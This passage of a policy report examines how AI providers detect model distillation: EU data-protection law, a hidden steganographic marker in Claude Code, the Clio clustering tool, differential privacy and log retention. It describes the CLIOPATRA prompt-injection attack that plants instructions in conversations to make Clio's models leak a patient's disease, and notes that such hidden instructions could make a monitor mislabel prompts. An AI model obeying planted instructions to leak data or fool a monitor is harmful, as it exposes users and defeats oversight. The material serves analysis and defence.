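The rule may still apply to a provider that has a different company or employee make the final decision. In SCHUFA (2023), a lender refused a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By analogy, a distillation score from an outside detection firm could be an automated decision if the AI provider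 routinely banned everyone above a threshold.

Human review has to be more than a formality. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. The court found that human involvement in those decisions was little more than symbolic. A reviewer of distillation flags would need enough evidence, time and authority to reject the software's conclusion.

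Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. When a provider relies on the contract or consent exception, it must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision, and it may also have to explain the decision. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), the CJEU held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. The provider could therefore keep a sensitive threshold from a distiller while disclosing it to the court or regulator.

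Temporary measures are easier to defend. Slowing down an account or hiding the model's reasoning traces from it while an employee checks a flag may not significantly affect the user, though a business that depends on fast answers could argue otherwise.

### Why consent works badly

Consent to monitoring must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Users have little choice if they must accept monitoring to get any access, but if monitoring is optional, distillers can avoid it by refusing. Users can also withdraw consent at any time, as a distiller would. They cannot consent on behalf of other people described in their prompts, such as a sister or a patient.

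The customer's contract is a weak legal basis for this monitoring. The GDPR allows processing that is necessary to perform a contract, but a model can answer a question without checking whether the customer plans to train a competitor. Writing the monitoring into the terms of service does not make it necessary. Legitimate interest is therefore usually the more suitable basis for ordinary metadata, but for text the provider needs more than that basis alone.

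### When the customer is a business

Many prompts reach a provider through another company's product. In the earlier example of the clinic that has patients' letters translated, the provider must follow the clinic's documented instructions. Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides on its own purposes for processing data becomes a controller for that processing. The provider would probably become a controller in this way if it searched the letters for signs of distillation.

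It would then have to tell the patients about the search. They may never have heard of the provider, so they are less likely to expect the search than people who opened an account themselves. The clinic also needs a lawful reason to make the letters available for this second purpose, and medical confidentiality may prevent it from agreeing.

The GDPR requires processors to take security measures to protect personal data. A provider could describe a search for an intruder who might steal the clinic's letters as one of those measures, but that description fits poorly when the search is for someone copying translation skills. To reduce the conflict, the provider could examine only volumes, payment details and connection data for business customers, and ask the customer to investigate if anything looks suspicious. This would miss some distillers, but the customer knows who its users are and may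 be able to explain unusual traffic without showing anyone their letters.

### Suspects and bystanders in different countries

The GDPR applies to processing in the context of a company's establishment in the EU, wherever the computers are. It also covers companies outside the EU when they offer services to people there or monitor behaviour that takes place there. It therefore protects a user in Lyon whose prompts an American provider screens, but it may not protect a researcher in Beijing who uses an account with the provider's American branch, unless the processing is connected with an EU establishment.

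The provider usually cannot apply these different rules during screening, because distillers use false addresses and proxy resellers. An account that appears to be in Frankfurt may belong to a laboratory in Hangzhou, and a reseller's account may carry prompts from both cities. The provider has to process bystanders' data to find the suspects, and it must do so lawfully. A suspect's real location becomes useful only later, when the provider decides whether to identify or name that person.

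China's Personal Information Protection Law is also meant to apply abroad. It covers foreign organisations that analyse or assess the behaviour of people in China, and linking accounts to researchers at a Chinese laboratory fits that description. Unlike the GDPR, it has no general legitimate-interest basis for processing personal information, though it allows reasonable use of information that people have made public. China would struggle to enforce a penalty against an American provider with no business there, but under the law its authorities can blacklist foreign organisations and restrict the personal information they receive from China.

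## A hidden marker in users' software: Claude Code

The logs in Breyer recorded what visitors sent to a server. Anthropic also collected information from its customers' own computers through Claude Code, an AI agent for programmers that can read files, edit code and run commands. From version 2.1.91, released on 2 April 2026, the program checked some users' time zones and server addresses and hid the result in the punctuation of a sentence it sent to the model. Anthropic removed the check on 1 July, after outside developers exposed it.

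### How the marker worked

Claude Code normally sends its requests directly to Anthropic. A user can redirect them by entering another address in the ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL setting. Anthropic's documentation presents this as a supported way to connect the program to a gateway, a server that passes requests on to a model. Companies run gateways to control spending and keep records, and proxy resellers use the same setting to route their customers' requests.

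*Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) includes the relevant code from version 2.1.196. If the user had entered a custom address, the program compared its hostname (the server's name, such as api.deepseek.com) with a list of domains and a list of 11 keywords. *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* (Schmalbach, 2026) reports 147 domains, mostly those of Chinese companies and services that appeared to resell Claude. The keywords included "deepseek", "moonshot" and "minimax". The program also checked whether the computer used the Shanghai or Urumqi time zone, the two that cover mainland China.

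It then encoded the results in a line that told the model the date, such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30."

| What the program found | What it changed in the line |
|---|---|
| Hostname on the domain list | A curly apostrophe instead of a straight one |
| Hostname containing a keyword | A third character that looks like an apostrophe |
| Both | A fourth such character |
| Shanghai or Urumqi time zone | Slashes instead of hyphens in the date |

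Four apostrophes and two date formats give eight combinations, or three bits of information. The apostrophes look almost identical, but each has its own character code. Hiding a message in ordinary-looking text is called steganography. Anthropic also scrambled the two lists so that a simple text search of the program would not find them. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) reports that the release notes for version 2.1.91 did not mention the check.

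### What Anthropic could learn, and about whom

Users who connected directly to Anthropic sent the ordinary date line, even from Shanghai. Users of a custom address also sent it if the address matched neither list and their computer used a time zone outside mainland China.

The marker contained the category to which the custom address belonged, but not the address itself or any code, files or prompts. Schmalbach found nothing in this part of the program that looked up the user's public IP address, inspected network connections or searched for a VPN, which disguises a user's location. However, Thereallo's code shows that the program could put the user's email address in the same block of text as the date. When it did, anyone who received the marker could connect it to a person.

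The marker went first to the gateway, and Anthropic saw it only if the gateway forwarded the date line unchanged. Schmalbach did not capture live traffic to check how often this happened. Someone who used Claude Code with a DeepSeek model would have sent the marker to DeepSeek, and Anthropic might never have received it.

Anthropic has not disclosed what it did with the markers that reached its servers. It could have used them to suspend accounts, to choose accounts for closer inspection, or only to count resellers.

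### Discovery and removal

According to The Decoder, a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 first exposed the check. Thereallo published the analysis of the code on 30 June. Schmalbach compared older versions and found that version 2.1.90 contained only a plain date. The security researcher Adnane Khan confirmed the behaviour in three versions, according to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* (2026).

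Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, called the marker "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He wrote that the team had since introduced stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the marker. Version 2.1.197 came out the next day without the code, and its public list of changes did not mention the removal either.

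Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) noted on 7 July that Anthropic had not published a detailed account of what happened. The next day, Anthropic told AFP that Claude Code had checked the device's time zone and whether requests went through a domain tied to an unsupported region or "a known problematic entity" (AFP, *China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool*, 2026). This matches the published code but does not explain how Anthropic used the results.

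### "Spyware" and "backdoor"

The statement to AFP was a response to a Chinese regulator. On 8 July, the National Vulnerability Database, a platform run by China's industry ministry, warned of a "backdoor" in Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. Reuters reported that the platform alleged the program could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to remote servers without consent, and advised users to uninstall or upgrade it.

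A backdoor usually means a hidden way into a system. The marker sent information out but gave nobody access to the user's computer. eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* (2026) notes that no public independent audit has shown remote control or theft of code. The allegation about location is partly right, since a time zone gives a rough location. The published code does not support the allegation about identity unless the email address counts, and the program added that separately from the marker.

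"Spyware" also suggests collecting far more than three bits of information about a connection. Even the Chinese security company Antiy, in *From Paper "Preannouncement" to Crossing the Line* (2026), considered the label inappropriate on the evidence, although it accepted "backdoor risk". Schmalbach's term, "covert route fingerprinting", is more accurate because the program classified a user's connection and concealed that it was doing so.

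Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, citing "back-door risks" in a memo quoted in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026). The ban is poor evidence that the program was dangerous, because Anthropic had accused Alibaba of distillation a few weeks earlier and Alibaba told its staff to switch to its own coding assistant.

### Better at finding resellers than distillers

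The marker was probably a fairly good sign of unauthorised resale, because the domain list named the resellers' own websites. It was a much worse sign of distillation. Suppose 10,000 people reach Claude through a listed reseller and 20 of them collect answers for a competitor. The program would mark all 10,000 the same way, so only 0.2% of the marks would identify a distiller.

Combining the marker with other signals would not help much. Most of these resellers' customers are likely to be in China, so once Anthropic knows that a request came through a reseller, the time zone adds little information.

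The lists could also flag people who had nothing to do with either practice. The first entry, "cn", matched every address ending in .cn. Another matched aliyuncs.com, which Alibaba's cloud business uses for its customers' servers, so a European company that ran its gateway there would have received the mark. The program searched for keywords anywhere in the hostname, so a gateway called eu01ai.example.com would have matched "01ai", which was presumably meant to identify the Chinese laboratory 01.AI.

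Distillers could easily avoid the check. Thereallo points out that they could change the hostname or the time zone, or alter the program. A reseller could also replace the unusual apostrophes before forwarding a request. A distiller who sent prompts to the API with software other than Claude Code would not have produced a marker at all. Thereallo concludes that the check "mostly punishes" ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate set-ups. "Punishes" may be too strong, since no one has shown that Anthropic took action against such developers. They did, however, have less reason than a distiller to disguise their connection.

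Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of secretly forwarding their own customers' prompts to Claude, and the marker could have been strong evidence of this in one case. If a developer had pointed Claude Code at DeepSeek's official API but the marked request reached Anthropic anyway, somebody must have forwarded it. Anthropic would still have had to rule out a private gateway with "deepseek" in its name. It has not reported finding any forwarding this way.

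### Reading information from a user's device

European law protects information on a person's device separately from personal data. Under paragraph 3 of the ePrivacy Directive's *Article 5 Confidentiality of the communications*, a company may store information on a user's device, or access information already stored there, only if the user has consented after receiving clear and comprehensive information. The rule does not apply to storage or access whose sole purpose is to transmit a communication, or that is "strictly necessary" to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested.

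This rule, often called the cookie rule, covers much more than cookies. In Guidelines 2/2023, the EDPB (2024) explains how it applies to newer tracking methods. The main tests are whether an operation concerns information, involves the user's device, and amounts to storage or access. The information need not be personal data. The guidelines also cover local processing, in which software on the device computes a result and sends it over a network.

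On this reading, Article 5(3) probably covered the marker, because the program read two settings on the user's computer, the time zone and the custom address, and sent out a result based on them. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and lawyers writing for Mondaq (2023) considered the EDPB's reading of "storage", "information" and "access" very wide.

Anthropic could reply that Claude Code had to read the custom address anyway to send requests, and needed the time zone to give the model the right date. Both uses probably fall within the exemptions, but comparing the address with a list of Chinese companies is a different use. European data protection authorities advised in 2012 that a cookie with several purposes is exempt from the consent rule only if every purpose is exempt, and the same reasoning would apply here.

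The check does not seem strictly necessary to provide a coding assistant, since Claude Code worked without it in version 2.1.90 and again in version 2.1.197. Anthropic could argue that it cannot offer the service if resellers and distillers exploit it, but that argument would stretch the exemption to almost anything that protects a company's revenue. No court is known to have ruled on a comparable marker.

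The rule would protect a developer in Berlin who used an employer's gateway, even if the gateway matched neither list, because the program still read and classified the settings. Anthropic would have a better defence in that case, because the developer's computer sent the same date line as everyone else's and the company arguably learned nothing from it.

### Fairness and notice

The GDPR also applied if Anthropic could link a marker to a person through an email address or an account. The company then had to meet the legitimate-interest test and process the data lawfully, fairly and transparently. Olejnik invoked the latter principle in a complaint against OpenAI.

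According to Antiy, Anthropic's privacy policy listed the time zone among the technical data it received automatically. But the policy did not explain that Claude Code compared custom addresses with a list of companies, or that it put the result in the text sent to the model. A user who read the policy would have had no reason to suspect that a sentence about the date contained a judgement about their connection. That makes it difficult to call the processing transparent, and a company that disguises a check will also struggle to show that users could reasonably expect it.

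No European regulator is known to have acted over the marker. An earlier complaint about different Anthropic software shows how slow and uncertain enforcement can be. In April 2026, the blogger That Privacy Guy (2026) complained to Malta's data protection authority that Anthropic's desktop app had written configuration files for seven web browsers to a computer without consent. The authority sent the GDPR part of the complaint to Ireland, where Anthropic has its European subsidiary. It declined to investigate the ePrivacy part because Anthropic has no establishment in Malta, and advised the blogger to complain to the Irish authority. The blogger doubts that Ireland will investigate something that happened on a computer in Malta. The GDPR has a procedure for assigning cross-border cases to a lead authority, but the ePrivacy Directive does not, so a complaint about the marker could run into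 the same problem.

### Singling people out by location

Antiy objects mainly to the regional restrictions themselves. It argues that a company that trained its models on the whole world's knowledge should not refuse service to people because of where they live. Anthropic justified the restrictions in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) by saying that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. This dispute would be the same if Anthropic had checked users' locations openly.

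A narrower objection is that location is a poor reason to suspect somebody of distillation. A Danish engineer working in Shanghai would have received the slashes in the date if she used a custom address, while a distiller there could have avoided them by changing one setting. The check also only partly enforced the regional rules. According to *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code* (Bork, 2026), Anthropic has blocked users in Hong Kong as well as mainland China since July 2024, but the program ignored Hong Kong's time zone.

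A user's time zone setting can also hint at their ethnicity, because many Uyghurs in Xinjiang use Urumqi time, which is two hours behind the official Beijing time that most Han Chinese residents use. Claude Code gave both time zones the same mark, so the message didn't reveal which one a user had set. Recording the exact time zone would have been more intrusive and no better at finding distillers.

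### The case for secrecy

Anthropic had good reasons to look for resellers. Belanger cites a Washington Post report that subscriptions costing $100 a month sell for as little as $12 on the unauthorised market. Anthropic had never allowed access from China, as a spokesperson told the South China Morning Post. The check collected little, and only from users with custom addresses. According to Agentpedia, the most popular comment in one Reddit discussion dismissed the affair on the grounds that ordinary software collects far more.

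Announcing the check would also have made it easier to avoid. A reseller who knew about the apostrophes could have corrected them with one line of code. While the marker remained secret, even a weak signal may have revealed resellers who thought they had hidden their activity.

But a secret inside a program on customers' computers is hard to keep, because any customer can examine the program. This one stayed secret for 89 days after the release of version 2.1.91. A provider can hide detection rules much longer on its own servers, where distillers can't read the code. It can also collect signals there without reading users' settings, since a gateway's IP address arrives with every request.

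Anthropic could have told users about the check without listing the domains. Schmalbach suggests Anthropic could have announced that prompts may include routing metadata. Thereallo proposes a documented data field in place of the altered punctuation. With either approach, some resellers would have known what to look for, which would probably have shortened the marker's useful life. But companies could also have asked whether their gateways matched the lists and corrected mistakes.

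Notice alone would not have made the check lawful in Europe. It would have met much of the GDPR's transparency requirement, but Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive would still have required consent unless an exemption applied, and distillers would have refused it.

It is hard to judge whether the secrecy was worth the harm it did, because Anthropic has not published how many resellers or distillers the marker helped it find. Shihipar's statement that stronger measures had already replaced the marker suggests that it was of little use by the end. The secrecy considerably damaged trust in a program that has access to people's files. Thereallo wrote that the hidden signal "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". It was also Anthropic's second such controversy in a month. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that the company had apologised in June for initially obscuring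 when it applied safeguards in its Fable 5 model, and had admitted that it made "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic could instead have blocked unsupported gateways openly, as Schmalbach suggests. Resellers would have moved to new addresses, and some honest users would have lost access by mistake. But developers would have known from the error message that something was wrong and could have complained, whereas they have no reason to ask about a changed apostrophe.

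## Analysing conversations in aggregate: Clio

The marker in Claude Code classified one user's connection at a time. Anthropic had already built a tool that starts from patterns across many conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024) presented it as a way to study how people use Claude without analysts reading what they wrote. Anthropic uses another version to find accounts that work together, so the same method might find distillers with less intrusion.

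### From conversations to clusters

Clio processes a sample of conversations in five steps:

1. A small language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions are to leave out private details.
2. An encoder turns each answer into a vector, and an algorithm called k-means groups similar vectors into clusters.
3. Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
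4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
5. Another model rates each summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that fail.

Analysts see only the remaining summaries and some statistics. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages, Clio assigned 94% to the right one of 20 subjects. On invented conversations about harmful subjects, the figure was 84%. Tamkin's group also ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and had a model check for private information. The model found some in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the answers from the first step and none of the cluster summaries. These results concern accidental leaks and are weak evidence about deliberate attempts to cause one.

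Anthropic now calls the research version Anthropic Insights and has begun to share its results with outsiders. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The groups received cluster descriptions and counts, but no conversations. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published clusters, and they identified none. This is good evidence about the published data, but the test assumed an outside attacker. Anthropic's list of risks expressly excludes its own internal use of the tool, which is the use that matters in a search for distillers.

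### Finding accounts that work together

Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes a different version of Clio for safety work. This version omits two of Clio's protections, the removal of small clusters and the final audit, and a small number of authorised employees can trace its results to individual accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues report three kinds of abuse that Clio helped uncover. In one, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke a rule by itself, but together they revealed a spam operation. In another, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. In the third, unusual traffic led Anthropic to accounts reselling access to Claude. Several of these operations varied their wording enough to escape a search for identical text, but Clio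 still grouped their conversations by meaning. Designated employees investigated the accounts before Anthropic removed them.

The same steps should find some distillation attempts. The data-analyst prompts in Anthropic's February disclosure resemble the spam case. A provider could also add questions to the first step, such as whether the user wants the reasoning behind a finished answer, or wants answers graded against a marking scheme. A large campaign would still be visible in a sample. If a provider analysed 1% of its conversations, the sample would include about 1,500 from a campaign of 150,000 single-exchange conversations, but only about seven from an account with 700 conversations.

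But if a distiller asked for ordinary coding help, their conversations would be spread across clusters full of other programmers. Innocent users can also look coordinated. The Imperial team traced one cluster of unrelated users to a popular open-source tool they were all running, because the cluster's description repeated phrases from the tool. A search for shared templates could flag those users as a campaign. The research version could instead miss a real distiller, because it would drop a cluster that came from a single account.

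Tamkin's group acknowledges that Clio cannot determine a user's intentions or prove that misuse is absent. Their paper describes successful investigations but not how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent, so it gives no false positive rate for enforcement. Anthropic did not automatically ban accounts based on clusters alone, partly because some users in a bad cluster may have done nothing wrong.

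Clio's summaries may be anonymous, but the conversations they are based on remain personal data for Anthropic under EDPS v SRB. Any anonymity the summaries have ends when an authorised employee traces a cluster back to its accounts, which someone has to do before Anthropic can ban anyone.

### An attack on the privacy layers

Clio's protections depend on language models following instructions, and an attacker can give the models other instructions. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested this on a local copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public dataset. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease.

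The attacker wrote a conversation containing the known details, so that Clio would place it in the same cluster as the patient's. The attacker also hid instructions in it for the first model to copy the text unchanged and for the summarising model to reveal the patient's disease. The attacker then submitted one copy fewer than the minimum cluster size, so Clio would keep the cluster only if it also contained the patient's conversation. The attack recovered the disease in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when it appeared to succeed.

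Anthropic considers such an attack impractical against its real studies. The attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing a study's questions or dates, and those conversations would have to get through random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. (Kairouz also helped to develop a rival system at Google.) The attack worked on fewer targets as the dataset grew, which partly supports Anthropic's objection, but the experiment still shows that all the layers can fail together. It also suggests that a distiller could avoid detection by hiding instructions that make Clio describe the distiller's prompts as something harmless.

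### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does not depend on how a language model behaves. It limits how much one record can affect what an analysis publishes. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one conversation, M is an analysis that includes some randomness, and S is any set of possible results. The analysis is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S:

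Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The number δ allows a small exception and is usually close to zero.

Suppose Anna asks a chatbot about a rare illness. Without her conversation, the provider's report would mention the illness with a probability of 10%. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, including her conversation can raise that probability to at most 11%, so a reader who sees the illness mentioned learns almost nothing about her. With ε = 1 the limit is 27%, and with ε = 2 it is 74%.

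An analysis can meet this condition by adding random noise to its counts. With ε = 1, a standard method typically changes a count by one or two. This obscures whether Anna's conversation is included, but a campaign that adds 1,500 conversations to a cluster remains obvious.

Differential privacy is therefore suitable for looking for a campaign but not for deciding whether to ban an account. A differentially private result would be nearly the same without any one conversation, so it cannot show that a particular conversation belonged to a campaign. To find the accounts, the provider has to go back to data without this protection.

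### Urania and the accuracy it loses

Google researchers built *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a differentially private counterpart to Clio, and tested it on public chatbot conversations. Urania finds cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means and drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the summary from the most common keywords alone, so instructions hidden in the conversations cannot reach that model.

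Urania's privacy protections make its summaries less detailed. The table shows what share of the topics from a simplified version of Clio also appeared in them. The total ε includes 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

| ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
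| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at a total ε of 17 to about 300 at 5. Even an ε of 5 gives a fairly weak formal guarantee, because e⁵ is about 148. In the worst case the formula allows, a reader who thought there was a 50% chance that Anna's conversation was in the data could become 99% certain that it was.

A language model acting as judge preferred the summaries Urania produced to those from the simplified Clio in 62% to 70% of comparisons, though it gave both very low scores. Urania mainly lost coverage, so its results could omit a small campaign on an unusual subject.

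*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of the accuracy. It sorts conversations into categories chosen to suit an analyst's questions, then publishes an artificial table with similar statistics. On WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, a model using only this table answered 63% of factual questions correctly at ε = 1, compared with 6% for Urania. The comparison favours SHIP because Urania is meant for open-ended exploration. SHIP also failed to recover long sequences of changing topics within a session, so it might miss a campaign that is recognisable mainly by the order of its requests.

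Strong privacy is easier to achieve with large datasets, because the same noise matters less in a big cluster. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (November 2026), Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues reported using Urania on 2.1 million real Gemini conversations about images, with a total ε of at most 0.04. Leaving δ aside, the reader's 50% guess about Anna could then rise to at most 51%. Google was studying how people use image tools, not enforcing its terms.

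Urania's privacy guarantee covers each conversation separately. For a user with 100 conversations in the data, the effective ε can be 100 times as large, so an ε of 0.04 could become 4. Liu's group lists protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem.

### Screening in stages

A provider could combine these methods so that each step exposes fewer people than the one before, as data minimisation requires:

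1. Software groups recent conversations and compares noisy cluster counts with those of earlier weeks. Employees see no accounts and no text.
2. For a cluster that grows suspiciously, software scores the accounts in it under codes instead of names. The score could combine the share of an account's prompts that fit the template with timing and payment data. A separate team holds the key to the codes.
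3. Above a fixed score, a reviewer may open a small sample of the account's exchanges, beginning with the repeated parts. The system logs who opened what and why, and somebody outside the team checks the log.
4. The provider identifies the customer and acts only if the reviewer confirms the suspicion. The customer can appeal.

The first stage improves the second by making distillers less rare among the accounts being scored. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 500 belong to distillers, and the score has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. If the provider scores every account, it flags 450 distillers and 19,990 innocent accounts. If it scores only a suspicious cluster of 5,000 accounts that includes all 500 distillers, it still flags 450 distillers but only 90 innocent accounts. The real gain would be smaller, because the innocent accounts in the cluster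 resemble distillers more than the average customer does. Some distillers would also fall outside the cluster.

Anthropic has described parts of this design: the aggregate analysis, the restriction of traceable results to authorised staff, and manual review by designated employees in a secure environment. A user in lebovic's forum thread, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, quoted the company's announcement that its new privacy protections included logging human access. Anthropic's descriptions of Clio do not include a separate stage with coded accounts, or the score at which an employee may open a conversation. Google's Urania papers describe strong protection for aggregate research but do not cover enforcement.

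A newer arrangement removes human review by the provider. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a business can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that automated alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them. This could work well for a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee. But if the customer is itself the distiller, the alerts would only warn it that its campaign had been detected.

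### How long providers keep conversations

Each of these stages needs data collected over time. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days by default. A more recent Anthropic page, *API and data retention*, describes a stricter default, under which the company does not keep conversation content for most models unless a feature needs it. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI normally deletes user content after 30 days.

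Some businesses negotiate zero data retention, where the provider does not store prompts or answers after responding but can still analyse them as they pass through. Under these contracts, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged content for up to two years. For flagged conversations on consumer plans, Anthropic may keep the text for two years and the classifier scores for seven.

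Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required at least 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos 5 series, even on other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. The rule initially overrode zero-retention contracts, but eligible businesses can now use the Fable models without retention until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready. OpenAI offers approved business customers zero retention on its most capable models, so a provider that insists on keeping logs may lose customers to a competitor.

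Even 30 days is short for catching a slow distillation campaign. Someone who collects 360,000 exchanges over a year through 600 accounts sends about 50 per account each month, and a 30-day store never holds more than about a twelfth of the campaign. Khilar's detector compares each week with the previous four, so it needs 35 days of traffic, slightly more than the store holds. It was also less effective when growth was slow.

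A provider could delete the text on schedule and keep noisy weekly cluster counts for a year. The counts would show a slow rise in one kind of request without recording who sent it. To connect the rise to accounts, the provider would also have to keep account scores, which gradually become a profile of each customer. Once the provider has deleted the text, neither it nor the customer can check whether an old score was correct, so such a score is a reason to examine current traffic but a poor basis for a ban.

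### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

Other people can also demand stored conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.*). The order applied even if a user had asked OpenAI to delete the logs or a privacy law required their deletion.

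According to The Decoder, the order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without a zero-retention agreement. Most of them had nothing to do with the dispute. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called the order an "overreach".

Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that a further order of 9 October ended the general duty from 26 September, except for logs that OpenAI had already saved under the first order. In an October update to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the newspaper still wanted it to keep some user data from April to September. OpenAI no longer had to retain conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

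An order to preserve logs keeps them available for a later demand, though it doesn't require the provider to hand them over. The logs, vectors and account scores that a provider stores to catch distillers could become evidence in a copyright case, a divorce or a criminal investigation. A promise to delete them after 30 days is limited protection, because a court can suspend the deletion. The API customers with zero-retention agreements were better protected, because OpenAI had not been storing their conversations.

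## Identity checks and shared indicators: the US advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) urged American AI companies to watch their customers more closely and compare findings with each other. In their joint advisory, AA26-251A, the agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. If providers follow the advice, one provider's suspicion of a customer may reach its competitors and the government, where the customer has less chance of correcting a mistake.

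### What the agencies describe and recommend

The agencies allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies reach the models through the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, proxy resellers and aggregators, which sell access to many developers' models through a single API. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. Their software switches to another route when a provider blocks one, and checks answers for signs that the provider has tampered with them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the companies choose routes partly by price, and that StepFun spread its sessions over a pool of employees' accounts.

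The agencies say that aggregators automatically hide details about users. This helps distillers, but it also suits small firms that would rather not reveal their customers to every model developer, so missing metadata is a poor reason for suspicion.

The agencies want providers to detect unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, to alter the answers they give suspected distillers, and to correlate activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators. SecureWorld reports that providers should not tell suspected distillers about the altered answers, but should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators. To do this, a provider must tell these groups apart, but an evaluator who runs thousands of benchmark questions looks much like a distiller.

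### Who would trip the account signals

The advisory recommends three signals that don't require reading prompts: subscription-to-usage ratios, new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and throughput on the scale of a large company.

A subscription-to-usage ratio presumably compares what a subscriber pays with what the account consumes. Suppose a plan costs $100 a month and a typical subscriber's requests would cost $40 at API prices. If a reseller shares the account among 15 such people, their requests would cost $600. But a programmer who leaves several AI agents running overnight could use as much alone.

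New accounts often start slowly while their owners try things out. But a distiller replacing a banned account already has prompts waiting and can use the whole allowance at once. A company moving a finished product from another provider, an employee given a new work account mid-project, or a research group with a deadline can do the same. A start-up whose app suddenly becomes popular would have the throughput of a large company.

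Patient distillers can avoid all three signals by sending little traffic from each account, as in the Alibaba campaign that Anthropic described in June. The signals are better at finding shared subscriptions and hurried replacements for banned accounts.

They are still a reasonable place to start, because they intrude little. The provider could respond to a flag by raising the account's limit gradually or asking the customer what the traffic is for. Secretly reducing answer quality is harder to defend. As SecureWorld points out, now that the advisory is public, every heavy user has reason to wonder whether their own answers have become worse.

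### The evidence against the six companies

The advisory lists models and skills in unusual detail but includes little of the evidence behind them, and some of the details cannot be right as written. It accuses DeepSeek of distilling 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of the Claude, Gemini or Grok models on the list existed. Some of the listed models could have contributed to later updates of V3 and R1. But GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, after the alleged distillation period.

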